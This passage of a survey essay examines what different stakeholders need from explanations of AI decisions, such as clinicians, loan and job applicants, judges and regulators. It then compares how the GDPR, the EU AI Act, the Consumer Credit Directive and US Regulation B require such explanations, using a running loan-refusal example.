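The internal affairs division has to decide whether to believe a warning about an officer and what to do about it. If the model flagged the officer because of a run of stressful call-outs, quieter duties may help more than training. The officer wants to know whether the file is accurate and what would lower the score.

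Amarasinghe and colleagues worked out these needs from experience. Other researchers have interviewed people or watched them work. The table draws on both kinds of evidence.

| Who | Choice | Question | What helps answer it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to act on an output for this patient | Did I miss something, and is this a case the system gets wrong? | The part of the scan or video behind the output; known kinds of error | The model's inner workings |
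| Patient | Whether to accept the care offered | What did the AI contribute, does it work for people like me, and who is responsible? | The doctor's reasons; test results for similar patients | Technical detail |
| Loan or job applicant | Whether to correct, contest, reapply or go elsewhere | What counted against me, is it true, and who can change the decision? | The recorded facts, the policy and a person to contact | A ranking of features without their values |
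| Official or judge | What to decide about this person | How likely is what, and what does the score leave out? | The probability of a specific event; facts the model lacks | A label such as "high risk" |
| Defendant or benefit claimant | Whether to challenge the decision or reapply | Which facts and rules decided it, and would changing them be enough? | The source of the data; every separate ground for the decision | One true reason out of several |
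| Auditor or regulator | Whether to allow, restrict or stop the system | For whom does it fail, and how do people use it? | Error rates by group; features that matter across all cases | An explanation of one case |
| Purchaser | Whether to buy, and on what terms | Will it work here, and can we check? | Local tests; a right to inspect | Good results from somewhere else |
| Developer | What to fix | What has the model learned that it should not have? | Feature attributions; examples of errors | A rationale written for users |

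### Clinicians and patients

Clinicians may not be able to say in advance what they want explained. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months following a Norwegian team that had built a system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. When the team asked hospital clinicians what explanations they would need, the clinicians struggled to answer, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions.

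The first useful question came with the second infant, when the clinicians were slightly worried but the system put the risk at 1%. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could "see what the model has seen". The team then produced a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. For the next infant, Hanne and a colleague went straight to the stretch where the risk rose and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

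The system put the eighth infant's risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph shows clinicians where to look but gives no rationale. They supply the reasons from their own training, so a parent would get little from it. The study included only three clinicians and nine infants, and it cannot show whether the graph improved diagnoses.

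Clinicians who advised the UK medicines regulator did not find charts of features very useful. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on models that predict heart attacks. The data scientists thought LIME's feature charts were simple, but the clinicians said it would take too long in a busy clinic to work out how the listed features combined to put a patient at risk. Counterfactuals were also slow to use, and some proposed changes no patient can make, such as being younger. The clinicians wanted a short briefing beforehand on the data and medical knowledge behind the system, and on when to avoid using it.

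An explanation of one output cannot show a doctor when to avoid a system. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians in Liège, who focused on whether AI tools were reliable and properly validated. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that clinical studies can give clinicians good reasons to use a tool, and that ideally clinicians also know which kinds of cases it is more likely to get wrong. This could justify consulting the tool, but a clinician who disagrees with it about one child still needs something like Hanne's graph.

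Patients ask more about a tool's record and the people using it. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online discussions with 42 US patients about AI in heart care. The patients wanted to know how accurate a tool was, who made it, who oversaw it, what part it would play in their care and what it would cost them. One wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests".

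In the same study, 31 of the 42 said it was important for their provider to explain how they had made a decision based on an AI result. These patients were asking for a rationale, but from their provider. Koshmanova and colleagues heard something similar in interviews with 16 patients, one of whom said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it."

The US patients were unusually well educated (34 had at least a bachelor's degree) and were discussing imagined cases. Other studies also found that patients disagree about how much they want to know. Every patient who responded in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* wanted the use of AI declared in pathology reports. But a heart patient in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* only wanted to hear whether the result was good or bad, and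 was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved".

### Applicants for loans and jobs

Job applicants value explanations, but they value some other things more. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each feature changed the probability of someone choosing a system.

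| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | +28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| Gives a "meaningful explanation" | +12.8 points |
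| Has an independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

Participants valued an explanation or a review about as much when the system made more mistakes. If applicants wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should want them more from such systems. Wang and colleagues take the overall pattern to suggest that people value fair procedures partly for their own sake. However, participants saw only the words "meaningful explanation" and may have imagined the kind of reasons a good manager would give, so the result does not show that they would value a list of features.

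Applicants also want to be able to respond to the system. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Of the second group, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. The loan applicant wanted to negotiate with the system and tell it, "Hey, but look at this and that".

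In both groups, people's trust in an AI system depended more on who had built it, who was using it and who had certified it than on its features. One job applicant wanted employers at least to disclose that they were using such a system, so that nobody missed an opportunity because they didn't know how it worked. Some of the practitioners believed that explaining individual recommendations builds trust. The people affected were more doubtful, and one said that anyone with time to go through the explanations would have made the decision themselves.

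Vereschak and colleagues found their interviewees partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven decision subjects were engineers or software developers. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports the views of people with more at stake, who described instant rejections. One doubted that many blind applicants ever reach a person at the company. Participants believed that the systems often judged the layout and formatting of their applications. An employer could confirm or correct this by stating what its system assesses. If the applicants were right, they would also need a person with the authority to overturn the rejection.

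Human review can improve how applicants feel without improving the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection, but notes that this does not show that the reviewed decision was more accurate or fair.

### Judges, defendants and benefit claimants

A judge has to decide about the person in court, and may see no use for facts about how the model would treat someone else. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting US judges, all from districts that used the Public Safety Assessment risk tool, to think aloud as they decided whether to release invented defendants before trial. The researchers added counterfactuals, such as what the tool would recommend if a defendant had one fewer conviction.

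At first the judges thought the counterfactuals were real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying their role was to decide about the actual defendant. The counterfactuals did not alter their decisions.

The judges' view was reasonable, because a defendant's release should not depend on how someone with a different past would have scored. But a counterfactual can also show that a single old conviction changed the recommendation, and a judge could then ask what that conviction was for. The judges did not use counterfactuals this way even after coaching. There were only eight judges, but they reacted alike, and the decisions resembled those they make at work.

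*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges first need to know what a score means. A tool should state "how much risk, and risk of what". Mock jurors who see labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimate the probabilities these labels represent. Many tools also combine the risk of arrest for a serious crime with the risk of arrest for a minor one, although a judge may think only the first justifies detention. The tools do not account for individual facts that make a defendant more or less dangerous than others with a similar criminal record.

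A Wisconsin court addressed some of these gaps by requiring written cautions with every COMPAS score used in sentencing. Two of the cautions are that the weights are secret and that no study had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). These facts help a judge decide how far to rely on COMPAS in general, but they do not explain a particular score. Better explanations may make little difference if judges mostly decide without the tools. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

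Moore and colleagues want defendants and their lawyers to be told which data the system used, where the data came from and how they led to the recommendation. They add that the public might also demand to know why the system uses those factors and weights. A defendant would need this rationale to argue that a missed hearing counts for too much. These are the opinions of Moore and colleagues, who did not interview defendants.

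People who apply for benefits may want to know whether fixing the stated problem would get them accepted. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing. Their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact is enough to exclude them. A language model's explanation is that their assets are too high. This is true, but if they reduce their assets and reapply, the agency will refuse them again because of the home.

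The problem has an exact form. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and that the applicant may change without asking for something different. Changing the cited facts can lead to approval only if

C shares at least one fact with every set R

For this family, R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ only the home. An explanation that cites only the assets includes nothing from R₂, so acting on it cannot work.

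Arunkumar V tested how 20 language models explained refusals under seven rule systems. Where a refusal had several possible reasons, 17,859 explanations covered at least one of them completely. In 37% of these cases, the person would still have been refused however they changed the facts cited. For the five most advanced models, 92% to 99% of explanations could have led to approval.

Sometimes no explanation can help a person qualify. Arunkumar V examined every combination of facts that could lead to a public housing refusal for several reasons. In 86% of these combinations, facts that nobody could reasonably tell the applicant to change were enough for a refusal. The calculation counts rare and common combinations equally, so 86% is not the share of real families in this position. Applicants who are in it need to be told that reapplying is pointless unless the record is wrong or the rules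 change.

### Regulators, purchasers and developers

The regulators in Alattal and colleagues' workshops wanted to know which features mattered to a model across all patients, which groups it served badly, and whether clinicians could use explanations of individual cases safely. They had little interest in why the model had assessed one patient as it did.

The workshops compared three models of heart attack risk whose most important features differed. Age ranked first in one model and second in another, but was not among the third model's top five features, which included living in the North East. Regulators took such differences as a reason to examine several models before choosing one, and to ask clinicians whether the features made medical sense.

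Some of the difference may arise because the researchers measured importance differently for each model. The third model's ranking used odds ratios, which for a feature like age show the effect of a single unit, such as one year. Age can have a small effect per year and still matter greatly over a lifetime. A regulator would therefore need to know how the researchers made each list before drawing conclusions from the differences.

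Regulators also need to review a system again after they approve it. Moore and colleagues point out that a risk tool may be unbiased in one city and biased in another. It can also go out of date, for example when a new programme lowers the risk that defendants pose. Moore and colleagues recommend periodic audits in every jurisdiction that uses such a tool.

The evidence about purchasers is weaker because it comes from people who advise them or sell to them. Moore and colleagues want governments to require transparency in their procurement policies. This is sensible because a buyer can refuse the deal before signing, but may have to argue about trade secrets afterwards. Some of the practitioners whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed said that they build clients' trust by explaining how they prepared the data and how the system works. None of the seven decision subjects mentioned the developers'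 working process in connection with trust.

Developers can misjudge what others need by assuming that everyone wants what they want. The developers in Sporsem and colleagues' study expected clinicians to ask for technical explanations. Several later realised that they had been thinking of their own needs, because they felt responsible for the predictions and wanted to know which patterns the system had found.

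### Where the needs conflict

An explanation that helps one applicant qualify may help another game the system. Suppose Mara's bank announced that it approves people earning 30,000 who use no more than 65% of their credit. Some applicants would pay off debt, as the bank wants. Others would ask their card company for a higher limit, which lowers the percentage without reducing what they owe. The bank therefore has some reason to keep its exact thresholds private. It has no such reason to hide the 85% in Mara's file, because she cannot game the model by learning that her record is wrong.

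The risk is greater when a system controls access. Some of the rules in Arunkumar V's test determine who may edit a document. A complete list of reasons for a refusal would help an honest employee request the right permissions, but it would also show an intruder which checks to bypass.

Information that satisfies an auditor can overload a patient. In *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Krogsgaard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Danish patients whose doctors had used AI to spot growths in the bowel. One patient warned that just mentioning AI could make people wonder whether the procedure used two tubes and hurt more. Another thought "five lines" would be enough. But some wanted written information before the procedure, and one said following the AI's marks on the screen made it easier to hear bad news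 afterwards.

Stroud and colleagues suggest giving patients a short label and letting them ask for more. This would work well for error rates by group, which interest regulators but which patients also need to find out whether a tool works for "people like me". The regulator needs the whole table, while a patient may need only the row for their own group, explained by a doctor.

Stakeholders' needs also conflict over whether an explanation should be acceptable to people or true. Sheh and Monteath argue that someone puzzled by a service robot may be better off with a plausible account of its behaviour than with the actual one. Investigators checking compliance need to know the actual basis for a decision and how the model came to work that way. In credit, the same explanation may have to serve both purposes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)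 points out that a lender that could choose any plausible reason could give an innocuous one to hide discrimination. That reason might satisfy the applicant, and the regulator would miss the discrimination.

### Mara's refusal explained to five people

The bank could write the first two of these explanations when the model refuses Mara, and the other three after she shows that she uses 60% of her credit.

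| To | Explanation | Does it contain a rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | "We refused your loan because our records show that you use 85% of your available credit, which on an income of 30,000 leaves you little to fall back on if an unexpected bill arrives. If either figure is wrong, send us your latest statements and a member of staff will review the decision." | Yes |
| Loan officer | "The model gave this application 0.30, below the threshold of 0.50, because of the combination of an income of 30,000 and credit use of 85%. Nobody has checked the 85% with the applicant, and the model has no information about her savings. Ask about both before you send the refusal." | No |
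| Complaints handler | "We refused this loan because we do not lend to people on this income who are close to their credit limits, since an unexpected bill could leave them unable to repay. The applicant has shown that she uses 60% of her credit, so that reason does not apply to her. Score the application again with the correct figure." | Yes, and a reason to reconsider |
| Regulator | "We count heavy credit use against people on low incomes because we expect them to miss more payments, and the attached repayment records show whether they do. We also attach error rates for each group of applicants and tests of whether the model follows our policy." | Yes, for the policy |
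| Developer | "The model scored this application using credit use of 85%, but the true figure was 60%, because the record did not show that the applicant had paid off a card. Find out how many other records are out of date and score those applications again." | No |

The loan officer and the developer don't need a rationale because they are looking for mistakes, and the officer already knows the policy. The bank can honestly send Mara her explanation only if the tests it sends the regulator show that the model follows the policy.

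## What frameworks and laws ask to have explained

Mara's bank could send all five explanations voluntarily, but it would also want to know which ones it must provide. Frameworks for trustworthy AI encourage nearly all of them, on the grounds that explanation builds trust. Legal duties are narrower. They exist mostly so that people can check and contest a decision, and few clearly require a rationale.

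### The promise in the frameworks

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the group's four principles was explicability, which it called "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". Under this principle, organisations should be open about a system's purpose and capabilities, and should explain its decisions to the people affected as far as possible. The group added that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

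The group accepted that no one can always explain why a model produced a particular output. For these black boxes it recommended other measures, such as keeping records, letting auditors examine the system and being honest about what it can do. It wanted more explanation where mistakes would do more harm, so a parole decision would need more than a shopping recommendation. The group stated the link between explanation and trust as a principle and did not test it.

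Governments made a similar commitment in the OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Under the principles, people should get plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output where this is feasible and useful. Anyone harmed by the output should also get enough information to challenge it.

In NIST's framework, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system made a decision, and interpretability covers why. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and warns that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair. It also assumes that people see AI as risky partly because they cannot make sense of its outputs. If that is right, a good explanation will make a system seem less risky, whether or not it actually is.

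The most detailed of these texts, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), lists six kinds of explanation. It comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI.

| Kind | What Mara would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to her refusal, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the model, and whom to ask for a review |
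| Data | Which of her data the bank used, and how |
| Fairness | What the bank does to avoid bias, and whether it treated her equitably |
| Safety and performance | How the bank makes sure that the model is accurate and reliable |
| Impact | How the bank has considered the model's effects on her and on society |

The ICO and the Turing Institute expect a rationale explanation to identify the most significant features and turn them into reasons that support the decision and fit the recipient's circumstances. This is closer to what Mara's loan officer said than to a SHAP chart, but it relies on staff to find the reasons. If a model lowered applicants' scores for applying late at night, someone at the bank would have to explain why the time matters, and a plausible explanation might have nothing to do with why the pattern exists.

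The data explanation might help Mara more, because it could show her which figure was wrong. The safety and performance explanation would give her some evidence about whether to trust the model. Only one of the six explanations is a rationale, so the guidance treats other things as worth explaining too.

### What reviewers make of the promise

Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, reviewed 329 papers and reported that explainable AI can increase users' trust. They classified 53 of the papers under explainability and related topics, more than under any other heading, and only 22 under technical matters such as safety and accuracy. But they also cited findings that accuracy may influence trust more than explanations do, and that a justification can make people trust a system too much if it contains manipulative information.

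Two years later Afroogh was the first author of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a much more sceptical paper. Afroogh and colleagues take DARPA's aim of building users' trust as the standard, and argue that post hoc explanations of complex models fail to meet it. They accept that the same tools help developers find faults. But they think it is a mistake to try to explain black boxes to users, which takes effort away from checking outputs in practice and from building interpretable models.

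The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because an explanation can raise trust without giving people good reason for it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that many of them measured trust as if it were trustworthiness.

Mehrotra and colleagues also counted how many of the papers used each quality listed in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, and reliability and safety in three each. These counts overstate how much the papers neglected performance, since the word "accuracy" was common in their full texts. More worrying, 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate what they said about trustworthiness, so people who cite this literature as proof that explanation makes AI trustworthy are often citing a definition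 rather than a tested result.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law deals more with access to information than with trust. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its non-binding preamble.

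A dispute in Austria largely settled what a company must explain about an automated decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency, had assessed CK automatically, and CK had failed the check despite having a good credit score. An Austrian court found that the agency had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately explained why it could not. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to do.

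In case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, it must let people understand which of their personal data the system used.

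The Court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. If Mara's bank sent her all 400 trees, she would have a complete description of the model, but the bank would still be in breach. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Mara that the model would have approved her with credit use of 65%.

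The agency had also argued that its methods were trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports the Court's ruling that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a court or regulator in private. The court or regulator then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot simply exempt trade secrets from the right of access, as Austria had largely done.

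The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. The loan officer's policy would satisfy the Court only if it matches how the 400 trees produce decisions. But the ruling does not require the principles to be good. The lender that refused everyone from a particular postcode could comply by saying so clearly, although its rule might break laws against discrimination. The GDPR therefore entitles people to the data and the logic, which they can use to object, but they must work out for themselves whether the logic supports the decision.

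This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each score. The Court limited this workaround in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an agency's score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

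The 2025 ruling also goes further than some national courts had. Górski cites decisions in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only how they weight factors across all cases. Mara could learn from such weights that credit use matters a great deal to the bank, but not whether it mattered in her case. The Court's reference to a specific result makes it hard for a company to disclose only general weights.

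### Two explanations in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires explanations at two points, only one of which reaches the person affected. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. If the system can produce information that helps explain its outputs, the instructions must describe this too.

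If a software company built the bank's model, Article 13 would help the loan officer but not Mara directly. The company would have to provide facts about the model's data, performance and limits, and enough of its logic to interpret a score. It would not have to justify using any feature.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision was not solely automated.

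"Main elements" could mean the facts that most influenced the decision, in which case a short list of features and their values might be enough. It could also mean the grounds of the decision, including the policy under which those facts led to a refusal. The second reading suits the word "decision" better, since the bank makes the decision and the model only produces a score. A bank that sends only the features is taking a risk until a court settles the meaning.

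*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, which include many medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities needed to apply the rules. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, the European Commission had published contact points for only eight countries, three of them provisional.

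Article 86 of the Act was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore argue that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, and the amendment does not settle whether it would be right.

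### A right made for borrowers

Mara may not need Article 86, because it does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. The new Consumer Credit Directive does so for loans, and its rules have applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for human intervention. This lets the consumer get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

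The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski points out that the directive applies more readily than the GDPR, since automated processing need only be involved. He concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring. That may go slightly too far, because Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides the right. If a lender's explanation under the directive left out a main element of the decision, the applicant might still be able to request it under Article 86.

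The right to a review may help Mara more than the explanation, since somebody has to look at her file again. The same article also helps her by requiring lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information, so the bank's figure of 85% is a legal problem as well as an arithmetic error.

Whether the directive requires a justification is disputed. A lender could say that "logic" means how the model turns an applicant's data into a score, and that "effects" means how far the score determined the refusal. On that reading, the lender never has to defend its policy. On a broader reading, a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment must include why the facts suggest that the applicant might not repay.

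Some regulators already lean towards the broader reading. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to explain why its automated system had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high income. Applying the GDPR, the authority said that companies must give sound and understandable reasons for automated decisions. European data protection authorities have also endorsed guidelines under which companies should explain why they consider the categories of data they use relevant, which is close to justifying each feature.

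### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of reasons, and Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

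Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but it does not have to explain the connection.

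Regulation B therefore requires lenders to state the principal factors in a decision but not to justify it. A letter to Mara that cited her income and her use of credit would probably comply, even if it omitted the 85% figure. She could still find the mistake if the bank took that figure from a credit bureau's report, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act would entitle her to a free copy of the report.

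The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In the SHAP example, a similar choice of reference group changed Mara's largest factor from credit use to income. The choice would hardly matter for a model with two features, because the letter could name both. But the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so with 50 features the choice could determine which ones the applicant is told about.

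In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, issued guidance on complex models. It said that a lender could not use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for failing to explain a decision, or choose the closest reason on a standard form if the real reason was something else. The Bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give applicants the specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the Bureau's guidance on how that duty applies to AI.

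Colorado is extending similar duties beyond credit. Its SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that influence important decisions in areas such as work, housing and lending. After an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. People can also have false data corrected and ask for a human review. These rights would help Mara, but none of them requires the bank to defend its policy.

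| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it must contain | Justification required? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Data used and logic actually applied | No | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Accuracy, limits and enough logic to interpret outputs | No | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear | 2 August 2026 on paper |
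| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The applicant | Logic, risks and effects on the decision | Disputed | 20 November 2026 |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | Principal factors | No | Already applies |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The person affected | The decision and the tool's role in it | No | 1 January 2027 |

### Matching methods to the AI Act

A company that has to comply may hope that one of the standard explanation methods will do the job. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten of them against the Act. A legal expert on the team first worked out which properties each article requires. For Article 86, these were faithfulness, robustness and brevity. The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on more detailed properties, converted the ratings to a scale that ends at 1,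 and averaged the results:

score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Properties that the law seems to require only in part get less weight. Robustness under Article 86, for example, combines stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations) with resistance to deliberate manipulation, which counts half as much. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, scores 0.2 for stability and 0.6 for resistance, so its robustness is (0.2 + ½ × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33. The ratings give these results for four of the methods.

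| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The low score for LIME, probably the best-known method after SHAP, should worry any company that planned to rely on it. DiCE has the lowest possible rating for stability because it can suggest different changes each time it runs, so two applicants with identical records might get different advice about how to qualify.

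Katakam's test and Bilodeau and colleagues' proof both give reason to doubt SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness. The score reflects the mathematical properties of exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues note that approximations can be less faithful. If SHAP scored 0.6 for faithfulness, its overall score would drop to 0.67, the same as DiCE's.

The ratings are also partly a matter of opinion. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial estimates, then revised all of them after consulting the literature. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter which methods ranked highest, but the test did not vary the ratings. They say that a high score does not prove compliance.

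Article 86 requires the bank to explain what part the system played in its procedure. A method that examines only the model cannot supply that, however well it is rated. SHAP cannot show whether the loan officer read Mara's file or simply accepted the score, so someone at the bank has to know this and state it.

An earlier study, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety and liability, and the duty of company managers to check whether advice is plausible. It found that each area of law needs explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet the needs of any area, mainly because users cannot be sure that an explanation is correct or know how confident to be in it. A bank that used one method for every legal purpose would probably be using a poor choice for some of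 them.

### The case for justification

Górski thinks the search for a compliant method is mistaken. Technical explanations grew out of developers' needs, and in earlier studies he and others found that even lawyers did not know how to interpret them. He calls it "regulatory fiction" when a bank passes such explanations to a borrower, since the bank formally complies but tells the borrower nothing useful.

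Górski instead proposes reading the right to an explanation as a right to a justification. The bank would state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, then use them to argue for its decision. He compares a lender that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. A Polish judge usually follows the expert but is not bound to, and cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert reached the same conclusion. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score.

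The comparison is good because it places the duty on the institution that decides. It also fits the directive's purpose. Borrowers have a right to give their point of view and ask for a review, and they can use it better if they know what they are arguing against.

The argument is less secure as an interpretation of existing law. Górski relies on the words "significance" and "effects" to show that the directive requires an explanation of more than the system's logic. But those words refer to the automated processing and its effects on the decision, so a lender could meet the requirement by saying how heavily it relied on the score. His evidence about users also comes mainly from lawyers working with legal and tax documents, and borrowers might find a short list of features with their values easier to understand.

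A justification can also be unfaithful, and Górski's argument does little to address this risk. He separates how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it, and wants consumers to receive the defence. The Court's ruling offers some protection because it entitles Mara to the principles "actually applied". Together, the ruling and Górski's proposal would require the bank to state the policy its model actually follows and then defend it.

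Górski suggests that a large language model could write the justifications from the applicant's file and the output of methods such as SHAP. Because language models can invent things, he would add logical rules containing expert knowledge of how the scoring system works. These rules would prevent false statements in the letters only if they matched the scoring model, so the bank would first have to test whether its 400 trees behave as its experts believe.

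## Reliability, justification and contestation as other grounds for trust

Even if Mara's bank could not explain its model, it might offer her other grounds for trust. It could show that the model is usually right, that its decisions are fair, or that she can have a mistaken one changed. Philosophers who emphasise reliability or fairness tend to think explanations are unnecessary. Those who emphasise people's ability to contest decisions have usually demanded explanations, but recent work suggests that other information would often help people more.

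### A record of being right

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put an AI system's accuracy before its explainability. Doctors have long used treatments, such as paracetamol, that work for reasons nobody fully understands. A hospital that chose an explainable model over a more accurate black box would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for unnecessary tests. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out this argument before criticising it.

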